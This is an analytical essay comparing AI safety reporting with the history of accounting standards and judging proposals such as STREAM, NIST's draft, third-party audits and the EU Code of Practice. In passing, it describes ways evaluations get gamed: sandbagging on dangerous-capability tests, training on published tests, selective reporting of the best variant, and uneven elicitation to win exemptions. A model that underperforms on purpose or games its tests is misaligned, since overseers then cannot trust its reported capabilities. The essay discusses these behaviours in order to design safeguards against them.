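AI evaluators could measure comparability more directly by running one model through two laboratories' tests of the same behaviour and comparing the scores. They can do this because a fixed version of a model can take any number of tests, whereas accountants cannot put two companies through the same events. If OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests gave similar harmful-answer rates for each of ten models, readers would have good reason to compare the rates in the two companies' system cards. If the rates differed in a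 consistent way, evaluators could at least use the ten models' results to estimate how scores on one test correspond to scores on the other.

### International standards and enforcement

The largest natural experiment in shared accounting rules began in 2005, when the European Union required listed companies to use International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS) in their group accounts. Many other countries adopted IFRS around the same time. The EU wanted accounts to be more transparent and comparable, according to *Intended and unintended consequences of mandatory IFRS adoption*, a research review.

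Several studies of the change look at liquidity, which is how easily and cheaply investors can trade a company's shares. Traders who fear that others know more than they do leave a wider gap between the prices at which they buy and sell, so better accounts should narrow it. *Mandatory IFRS Reporting Around the World* (Daske, Hail and colleagues, 2008) covers more than 3,100 companies that had to switch, across 26 countries. Liquidity rose by about 3% to 6% on three of the four measures, with no clear change on the fourth. The benefits appeared only in countries with strict enforcement and strong incentives for companies to be open.

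Christensen, Hail and Leuz (2013), in *Mandatory IFRS Reporting and Changes in Enforcement*, tried to separate the effects of the new standards from those of the new enforcement. They surveyed regulators, auditors and academics to find out when each of 56 countries had substantially changed how it enforced reporting rules between 2001 and 2009, for example by creating a supervisory agency or reviewing accounts without waiting for a complaint.

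| Countries | Adopted IFRS | Strengthened enforcement | Effect on liquidity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, United Kingdom | Yes | At the same time | Rose 18–23% |
| Other EU countries | Yes | Not at that time | Little evidence of a gain |
| Sweden, Hong Kong, Turkey | Yes | Later | Rose around the change in enforcement |
| Japan | No | Yes, in 2005 | Rose around the change in enforcement |

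Countries with strong legal systems that adopted IFRS without changing enforcement generally saw no significant gain. Good standards therefore do not always work, even where a country already enforces its laws well.

Companies that had chosen IFRS before 2005 provide a useful test of comparability. Their methods hardly changed when the rules became compulsory, but they could now be compared with many more companies. Daske and colleagues found that these companies' liquidity rose, but found no statistical support for comparability as the reason. Christensen and colleagues found the increase only in countries that had also changed enforcement. If comparability had been the main cause, liquidity should have risen wherever other companies switched to IFRS.

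Other researchers give the standards more credit. Barth and Israeli (2013), in *Disentangling mandatory IFRS reporting and changes in enforcement*, argued that the same evidence suggests both the standards and enforcement mattered. Bonsall, Muller and Yu (2024), in *The Liquidity Effects of IFRS Adoption*, reproduced the main results, then used a narrower period, a broader measure of trading costs and a method that separates companies by liquidity. They found liquidity gains even in EU countries that had not changed enforcement. The gains were about three times as large for companies with very high trading costs as for those with very low ones. Outside the EU, they found only limited evidence of gains.

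Bonsall and colleagues also cite studies that measured comparability itself. Barth and colleagues found in 2012 that companies required to adopt IFRS had figures comparable with those of US companies, especially in common-law countries with good enforcement. Yip and Young, also in 2012, found that companies' accounts had become more alike, particularly between countries with similar legal traditions. *Exploring Accounting Comparability, Impact on Financial Reporting*, in the trade magazine The Accountant, notes that some scholars still doubt that IFRS raised comparability in general, because the changes varied so widely.

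The standards probably helped make companies comparable, but the evidence for enforcement is stronger. Japan already had national accounting rules to enforce, so its experience doesn't show that enforcement can replace standards. Most EU countries also had their own rules before 2005, which means these studies compare one set of standards with another. AI safety reporting is closer to American accounting in 1934, when an enforcer had few agreed rules to work with. Laboratories will probably need both common rules and someone to check compliance.

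### Too many options or too few

Even well-enforced standards leave companies hard to compare if they allow several ways to account for the same activity. American oil companies can still choose between two methods of accounting for exploration. Suppose a company drills ten wells for $10 million each and two find oil. Under the "successful efforts" method, it deducts the $80 million spent on dry wells from profit immediately. Under the "full cost" method, it can treat the whole $100 million as an asset and spread the cost over later years. The same drilling can therefore produce first-year profits that differ by $80 million.

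FASB tried to require the successful efforts method, but the SEC overruled it in 1978. In 1986 the SEC's chief accountant failed to win support for the same requirement, according to Zeff. Companies have to state which method they use, but a reader can't tell from this what a company's profits would have been under the other method.

A safety standard would have this weakness if it let each laboratory choose whether to test with its outside filters on or off. Laboratories would state their choice, but readers couldn't convert a result from one setup into the other. Requiring both results would solve the problem without deciding which setup is better.

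Removing every accounting option can also mislead readers. If all companies had to spread a machine's cost over ten years, a $100 machine would add $10 a year to expenses whether it lasted five years or twenty. The accounts would look consistent but hide a real difference. In the mathematical model in *Consistency as a Path to Comparability*, common methods let investors learn more about one company from other companies' reports, but make each company's own report less precise. This loss of precision is greater for companies whose business is volatile. AI models change quickly, so if every laboratory had to use the same harness, the results could soon give a poor picture of what new models can do.

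### Where the analogy with AI fails

In *One Year Later*, the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly (2025) argued that AI companies should follow the accountants of the 1930s, who standardised methods that businesses already used. The AI Disclosures Project, which O'Reilly co-directs, began with this idea. After a year, it acknowledged that it had made little progress at first because it was difficult to find a standard language for such a new technology. Accountants had centuries of bookkeeping practice to choose from, whereas many AI tests are only a year or two old.

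AI safety also has no common unit. A company can add wages to the cost of a factory because both are in dollars, but nobody can sensibly add a 2% rate of harmful answers to a 24% success rate for prompt injection. Standards can still cover one hazard at a time, measured as the share of attempts that succeed under stated conditions. Companies also need judgement to measure things in dollars, as the oil wells show. But safety has no overall figure like profit, so a laboratory can always draw attention to the hazard on which it does best. A fixed list of results that every laboratory must publish would limit this.

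Safety scores are also harder to verify than financial accounts. FASB considers information verifiable if knowledgeable, independent observers could broadly agree that it represents what it claims to. An auditor can count a company's cash or recalculate the value of its inventory from the original inputs. An auditor could also recalculate a safety score from saved transcripts, but couldn't use them to detect an ability that the tester never managed to bring out. The transcripts are therefore much better evidence for a high score on a dangerous capability than for a low one.

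Financial auditors have a milder version of this problem, because a debt that a company never recorded won't appear in its books. They look for such debts by asking banks and suppliers. Someone auditing an AI model could similarly try to get it to perform better than the laboratory reported. Suppose a laboratory reports that its model solved 10% of a set of hacking tasks, and an auditor, after a week of work, gets the model to solve 30% of a large random sample of them. The laboratory's figure is clearly too low. If the auditor also gets about 10%, the figure is more credible, but someone with more time or skill might still get a higher one.

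Records of how much effort testers put into a test would help. O'Reilly's project shifted its focus from drafting standards to the logs that technology companies already keep to monitor their systems. With similar logs of safety tests, an auditor could check the effort that a laboratory reports.

The most serious difference between accounting rules and AI safety tests may be that a published test loses value once developers train on it. A company can't increase its cash by studying the rules for counting it. Accounting rules have a slower form of the problem. Until 2019 US companies could keep a lease off their balance sheets if, among other conditions, the payments were worth less than 90% of the asset's value. Some companies wrote contracts to fall just below 90%. FASB could wait decades to rewrite that rule, but a test question may become useless within months.

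A standard can avoid this by fixing the method and the disclosures while the questions change. It might specify how to write and select prompts, how many attempts to allow, how to check the grader and what to report. A third party could supply new private prompts every year. Scores on each new set would still not be comparable with earlier scores unless evaluators reran the older models or linked the tests, so the standard would need rules for that too.

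A standard that covered only disclosure would repeat the weakness of May's 1932 proposal. *The Partnership is Encouraged*, from the SEC Historical Society, recounts that the SEC soon held that disclosure could not cure deficient accounting. A laboratory might report that it tried each dangerous task once, with no tools. Readers would know that the result was a poor guide to the model's ability, but they couldn't compare it with a rival's result from 30 attempts with a full set of tools. A standard therefore needs some fixed testing requirements as well as disclosure.

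AI also changes much faster than accounting bodies have worked. OpenAI introduced SWE-bench Verified in 2024 and abandoned it in February 2026. The Accounting Principles Board took longer than that to issue its first opinion. In 1984, FASB created a faster body, the Emerging Issues Task Force, to settle narrow questions within existing rules. According to the SEC Historical Society, the task force reaches agreement if no more than three members object, and FASB must then ratify the result. A similar technical group could approve new versions of AI tests every few months while a slower body maintained the definitions and reporting rules. The technical group would be less useful for a new hazard that the existing definitions didn't cover.

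Some of the delay in setting accounting standards was deliberate. In 1991 FASB's parent foundation raised the number of votes needed for a new standard from four to five out of seven, to slow down controversial ones. After retreating on stock options, FASB took nine years to succeed, more because companies opposed it than because the accounting was difficult. Laboratories that expect to look bad under a common safety standard will have the same reason to delay it.

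## Judging the proposals for standard AI safety reporting

Researchers, companies and governments have proposed many ways to standardise how laboratories report on safety. These include a reporting checklist, draft guidance from NIST, plans for auditors and regulators, and several laws. Six questions show how much each would help a reader who wants to compare scores:

1. Does it define the metrics?
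2. Must laboratories state the conditions of each test?
3. Must they disclose changes of method?
4. Must they revise old scores after a change?
5. Must they reconcile their own figures with a standard one?
6. Does someone independent check the results, with consequences for a laboratory that gets them wrong?

Most of the proposals have a goal other than comparability, usually finding out whether one model is safe enough to release, so a proposal can do badly on these questions and still be worth adopting.

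### STREAM and the model reports of 2025

STREAM, a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, has 28 criteria. McCaslin and colleagues revised them after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. A report earns half a point for meeting a criterion's minimum requirements and a full point for meeting it in full. To meet the minimum on model versions, for example, a laboratory must state which versions it tested, whether any was the released version, and whether the safeguards were on. If it tested only an earlier version, full credit also requires an estimate of how much that version and the released one differ in capability.

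Several other criteria help with comparisons. A laboratory that runs only part of a test must give the number of questions it used and, for full credit, explain how it chose them. If it departs from the method recommended by an outside test's designer, it must say so and justify the change. It must also report results under other conditions, such as with different tools or safeguards, or state that it has no such results.

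STREAM applies to one document at a time, and information published elsewhere earns no credit. This saves readers from searching through old papers and blog posts. But a laboratory could rewrite its own test between two releases, describe each version fully in its report, and get full marks without mentioning that the test had changed.

One more criterion in the same format would close this gap. The minimum could require the laboratory to state what has changed in the test, the grader and the conditions since its last report. For full credit, the laboratory would also run its previous model on the new version of the test and publish the old and new scores together, or explain why it couldn't.

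In October 2025 Reed and colleagues checked the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM. Of the 23 criteria they assessed, 16 were at least partly met by one or more reports, including eight that were fully met. None of the reports met the other seven, which included giving an example question and stating what evidence would have changed the laboratory's conclusion.

The reports scored lower on individual tests than these totals suggest. OpenAI's report at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one test of laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long questions on biological risk. Anthropic's report met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google DeepMind's at most 5 of 19. All three reports came out before STREAM, so the results reflect normal practice in early 2025 rather than how well companies follow the standard.

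All three laboratories ran a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, but they also left out different information when reporting the results. Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals but no scores for human experts, while Anthropic and OpenAI gave the experts' scores but no intervals. If all three had reported both, readers could have compared the results much more easily.

To show why human scores matter, Reed and colleagues added experts' scores to Google DeepMind's chart of six tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro outscored the experts on three tests and may have matched them on the other three. On the virology test, however, the experts had taken the multiple-answer format, which is harder than the single-answer format the model took. The researchers disclosed this in a note under the chart, but the mismatch shows how easily even a paper about better reporting can put results from different formats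 side by side.

### NIST's draft and the guidance built on it

NIST's draft on automated benchmarks, AI 800-2, is voluntary and mainly meant for technical staff who test AI systems. Comparability is one of its design principles, according to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). The draft also covers recording test settings, tracking results, and sharing results for individual questions. The last of these would be especially useful for paired comparisons and for linking tests.

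Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark*, explains that the draft treats internet access as a particularly important setting. A model that can go online may find the answers there, so two models' scores on the same questions may measure different things if only one had access.

Guidance from NAAIMES, the international network, builds on NIST's draft and adds that evaluators who refine a test in several rounds should record what they changed each time, why, and how it affected the results. The SEC expects much the same from a company that changes one of its metrics. But the network's advice covers rounds of work on a single evaluation, and readers also need this information when a laboratory changes a test between releases.

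The Princeton researchers think that NIST's draft focuses too much on average accuracy. Suppose two AI agents each complete 70% of a set of tasks. One always fails the same 30%, and the other fails different tasks each time. Their scores are equal and comparable, but a customer can avoid giving the first agent the tasks it can't do. In a study of 14 models, the researchers found that accuracy had risen steadily while reliability had improved only slightly. They want evaluators to run each task several times and report how much the results vary.

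Another NIST project may make results harder to compare. In August 2026 the agency published a draft framework to help organisations build their own evaluations (ANSI, *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework*, 2026). A hospital choosing an AI system will learn more from a test based on its own work than from a general one, but two hospitals with different tests can't pool their results unless they also run a shared test.

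### Plans for outside testers and auditors

O'Reilly wanted AI companies to agree on a set of operating metrics, report them regularly and consistently, and create a process for updating them. These "Generally Accepted AI Management Principles" would standardize AI reporting as GAAP standardizes financial reporting. Auditors would get private access to the companies, and the public would examine the published figures. O'Reilly thought it was too early to write the standards, so the plan leaves most of the six questions open.

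A more concrete proposal from 2026 would have an outside auditor, rather than the laboratory, run release tests. The laboratory would give the auditor access to its model at least a week before release, and the auditor would test it by a standard method and publish the results at launch. If the laboratory also wanted a result from its own harness or tools, the auditor would publish both numbers. Readers could then see the total effect of the laboratory's setup, but not the effect of each part.

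Until such auditors exist, the proposal would have laboratories agree on methods for public tests and issue a joint report covering current and retired models. This comes closer than any other plan to requiring revised scores for old models. Its main weakness is that each laboratory would tell the auditor which tests to run, so unless the auditor had a fixed list, a laboratory could leave out a test on which its new model scored worse than its predecessor.

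The proposal's precedent is Euro NCAP, which has published independent crash-test ratings for new cars since 1997. Carmakers complained that the tests were too severe for any car to get the top rating, but a Volvo got it five months later. Carmakers take part voluntarily because good ratings increase sales.

Good safety scores may not sell AI models as well as they sell cars. A driver benefits from a car that protects its occupants, but the victims of an AI-assisted cyberattack may never have used the model. Customers therefore have less reason to pay for a model that resists misuse. Governments and large companies could make up for this by buying only models that a third party has tested, as the proposal also suggests.

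Euro NCAP has revised its car safety tests repeatedly, and it marks ratings from different periods as not comparable. That warning is enough for most car buyers, who are choosing between current cars. A regulator who wants to know whether AI models are becoming more dangerous also needs anchor models that have been run on both the old test and the new one.

Using outside evaluators doesn't guarantee full reporting. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) scored 20 reports by developers and outside evaluators from 0 to 2 on how thoroughly they explained their work. The average was 0.86, but reports scored only 0.35 on the testers' access and resources, and 0.15 on how the testers were chosen and paid. The level of detail also varied widely within one developer's documents. Four from Google DeepMind averaged 1.00, 0.67, 0.56 and 1.44 in order of release.

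Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose audits of whole companies, based on confidential information. They define four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice. The second, the near-term goal for the leading developers, gives auditors more access and relies less on what the company tells them. The top two levels aren't feasible yet. At the highest, auditors could rule out material deception by the company.

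Readers could use these levels to judge how far to trust each audit, but the levels wouldn't make the audits' scores comparable. Auditors could define their own metrics instead of accepting the company's. This prevents a company from choosing the most flattering metric, but two companies with different auditors could end up with results that nobody can compare. A shared set of core tests, to which auditors could add their own, would avoid most of this problem.

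Brundage and colleagues also propose that audit findings lapse automatically when a key assumption no longer holds, for example after a major change to the model. Staufer and colleagues similarly want each report to state what would make its findings obsolete. Expiry rules would stop readers from treating an old score as current, but they would not produce a new one, so a comparison over time would lose a data point.

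### Plans for a standards body or regulator

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that writes and enforces rules for Wall Street under SEC supervision. According to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026), the body would develop test protocols and promote good practice for model cards. Laboratories would voluntarily share models with it up to 30 days before release and work with it to fix any problems.

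Shared protocols would help readers compare laboratories. But the body would also update its evaluations regularly, and without a rule for handling old scores, each update would leave new scores that can't be compared with earlier ones. This would also affect the body's own decisions, because it would use benchmarks to determine which models count as frontier models. If it replaced a test with a harder one and kept the same cut-off, a model that qualified under the old test might not qualify under the new one.

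In August, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan for a federal regulator that would set minimum standards for developers' safety frameworks and examine whether developers meet them. The rules would apply only to companies that have trained or begun to train a model with at least 10²⁶ computing operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.

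These companies would also file confidential reports on how far AI has automated their own AI research, every quarter and within four business days of discovering a material change. ARI took the idea from the regular and urgent reports that listed companies file with the SEC. The main figures would be ones an auditor can check, such as the share of computing power used for autonomous research or the share of AI outputs that a person reviews. Estimates like "researcher-equivalent hours" would only supplement them. Relying mainly on auditable figures is good for comparisons, since two companies are more likely to count computing power the same way than to agree on how many hours of human work an AI has replaced.

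The plan leaves the measurement rules for the regulator to write. Those rules would need to cover changes in measurement method, because the urgent reports are about changes in automation. Suppose a company reports that AI used 20% of its research computing autonomously in one quarter and 30% in the next. If it broadened its definition of "autonomous" in between, there may have been no increase. The company should have to disclose the new definition and use it to recalculate the earlier quarter's figure.

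ARI would protect developers who find and correct their own filing errors in good faith, and penalise those who knowingly make false statements. This would reduce the temptation to pass off an error as a change of method. But the public would see little of the data. The government would publish findings aggregated across the industry, which can't be used to compare two laboratories, and companies would publish summaries only in the category that covers safety, evaluation and oversight.

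### The EU's test for a "similarly safe" model

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to reduce the risks those models pose. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives detailed guidance on how to comply, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) states that adequate measures will often have to match the state of the art, unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out the risk.

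One of the Code's rules depends on comparing models over time. Developers who sign the Code must have independent evaluators test their models, unless they can't find a qualified evaluator or can show that the model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, reports that this judgement rests partly on comparable benchmark performance. A model that is "similarly safe or safer" can also be exempt from the duty to publish summaries of its safety framework and model report, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

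*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by FAR.AI, explains the idea with Anthropic's three sizes of model. Suppose a company trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku at the same time. If it can show that Opus, the largest, is safe and it gives Sonnet similar protections, the clause can let it skip much of the work on Sonnet. This makes sense, because a weaker model with similar protections is unlikely to be more dangerous.

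A faulty comparison can also exempt a model from outside testing. A developer that wants the exemption benefits if the reference model scores high on dangerous capabilities and the new model scores low, so it could put more work into eliciting the old model's abilities than the new one's. For example, if the reference model solved 40% of a set of hacking tasks with ten attempts per task and the new model solved 38% with one attempt per task, the new model is probably more capable.

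The Code offers some protection against this. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), it requires state-of-the-art elicitation that matches both the model's expected use and the abilities of people who might misuse it. NAAIMES notes that evaluations under the Code must also be valid and reproducible. If elicitation methods improve between two tests, the newer model will tend to score higher for that reason alone, but this mismatch errs on the side of caution because it makes the exemption harder to get.

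Noise is a bigger danger because it can hide a real increase. Suppose a developer tests each model on 100 separate tasks, and the true success rates are 40% for the reference and 50% for the new model. The difference would fail to reach statistical significance about 70% of the time. A developer should therefore have to rule out a material increase, not just report that the difference wasn't significant.

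The reference should always be a model that independent evaluators have tested. If each exempt model could serve as the reference for the next, five increases of two points would add up to ten points without any outside test.

### State laws and federal bills

Three American states have passed laws that require large developers to publish safety frameworks. The table draws on The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

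| Law | In force | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours; fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar to the other two, with annual independent audits from 2028 |

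ARI argues that laws of this kind don't guarantee that a framework is adequate. A duty to publish a framework doesn't guarantee comparable scores either, since a developer can publish one method this year and another the next. But a framework is a good place for a developer to make commitments, such as running its previous model on every revised test. The Illinois audits could help enforce such a commitment, since an auditor who checks the company's conduct against its framework would have something specific to look for.

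Three federal proposals were before Congress or in draft in early December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released. The draft SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

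A limit on growth would need a measure that means the same thing from one model to the next. When METR revised its task suite in January 2026, its estimate of the rate of progress since 2023 rose by about a quarter, although no model had changed. A revision like that could put a developer over a legal limit. Any such law would need a rule for recalculating earlier results before the regulator acts on a new result.

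### The six questions answered

The answers below apply if laboratories adopt each proposal in full. "Partly" means a rule is unfinished or applies only in some cases. A dash means the descriptions cited above include no such rule. The table omits the state laws and federal bills because they mostly cover who must report and who may intervene, rather than how to measure.

| Proposal | Metrics defined | Conditions stated | Changes disclosed | Old scores revised | Figures reconciled | Independent check | Main reason |
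|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM | Partly | Yes | Partly | – | – | Partly | Looks at one report at a time |
| NIST's draft and the network's guidance | Partly | Yes | Partly | – | – | – | Covers changes made during one evaluation |
| O'Reilly's principles | Partly | – | – | – | – | Partly | Leaves the standards to be written |
| Third-party release tests | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Auditors use one method; a joint report includes retired models |
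| Frontier AI auditing | Partly | Partly | Partly | – | – | Partly | Auditors choose the metrics, and old findings lapse |
| Hassabis's standards body | Partly | Partly | – | – | – | Partly | Shared protocols, but laboratories take part voluntarily |
| ARI's regulator | Partly | Partly | – | Partly | – | Yes | Protects corrections and penalises false filings |
| EU Code of Practice | – | Yes | Partly | Partly | – | Yes | Exemptions depend on comparisons with earlier models |

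The EU Code gets "Partly" for changes because developers must keep detailed records of their risk management for at least ten years. Regulators could use those records to trace a change in method even if the public never learned of it. The Code gets "Partly" for old scores because a developer that wants the exemption needs a comparable result for an earlier model.

None of the proposals fully requires laboratories to revise old scores, and only the plan for third-party tests even partly provides for a reconciliation. That plan does best on the first five questions but relies on laboratories to volunteer. The EU Code and ARI's plan have the strongest checks but contain less about measurement. Since accounting standards worked best where someone enforced them, a rule on revising old scores would probably achieve more in the EU Code or ARI's plan than in a voluntary checklist.

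### Objections and replies

Rerunning old models takes money and staff time just before a launch, when a laboratory is busiest. ARC Prize's most expensive test of GPT-6 Astra cost just under $50,000. Twenty reruns at that price would cost about $1 million, or 1% of the yearly training budget at which ARI's rules start to apply. A small developer would find this harder to afford, so a standard could require reruns only from the largest companies and only for headline metrics. Disclosure alone takes much less money and time. McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers for their criteria, and many needed only a few sentences.

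Audits cost more, and Brundage and colleagues accept that the cost rises with the level of assurance. To limit it, they propose automating the work and reserving the deepest audits for the companies closest to the frontier.

Developers can also game a fixed test by training on it. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance on Blind Test* reports that NIST has started a programme that tests models on data they haven't seen, initially for models that handle both images and text. However, secret questions do not stop a company from submitting ten equally good variants of a model and announcing only the best result. If chance moves each score independently by about one point, the best of the ten will be about 1.5 points too high on average. The tester should limit the number of submissions or publish all the results.

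Secret questions also don't stop a developer from aiming for a low score, as it might under a limit on perplexity or in a test of dangerous capabilities. Preventing this requires an outside tester who tries to elicit more capability from the model.

Some details are too dangerous to publish, such as the steps in a test on biological weapons. STREAM allows a laboratory to leave these out if it shows them to an independent third party, such as a government institute, which confirms in the report that it has seen them. The same arrangement would work for comparability, because an institute could confirm that two models were tested with the same questions, grader and time limit without revealing any of them. Laboratories can also publish a sample question with the dangerous parts blacked out, as OpenAI has done. Reed and colleagues think publishing a single example carries a much lower risk of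 contaminating training data than publishing a whole test.

Large developers may capture whoever writes the standard. They have most of the expertise, and members' fees fund FINRA, the model for Hassabis's body. The plan for third-party tests would bar AI companies from auditors' boards and keep any auditor from depending on a single funder. ARI would have developers advise on standards but not write them. Developers' fees would go through a fund run by the regulator, and no private examiner could earn more than a set share of its revenue from one developer. If two examiners reached markedly different results, the regulator would review both.

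Such safeguards deal with money and staff, but a developer could also influence the technical details. A developer that helps design a standard harness can include memory features that suit its own models, and on ARC-AGI-3 the choice of harness changed which company's model came first. A standards body should therefore publish its reasons for each design choice.

The last objection is that competitors who agree on common tests may break antitrust law. In September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). An agreement on how to measure safety is different because it doesn't restrict what anyone may sell or when. The legal risk would grow if laboratories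 also agreed on a pass mark or a release date, or showed each other unpublished results.

An independent tester could avoid much of the antitrust risk by dealing with each laboratory separately and publishing all the results under the same rules. A legal requirement would reduce the risk further, since laboratories would not need to agree on anything. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who responded opposed a formal exemption for AI companies but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could start with the simplest case, in which several laboratories run the same public test in the same way and publish their results.
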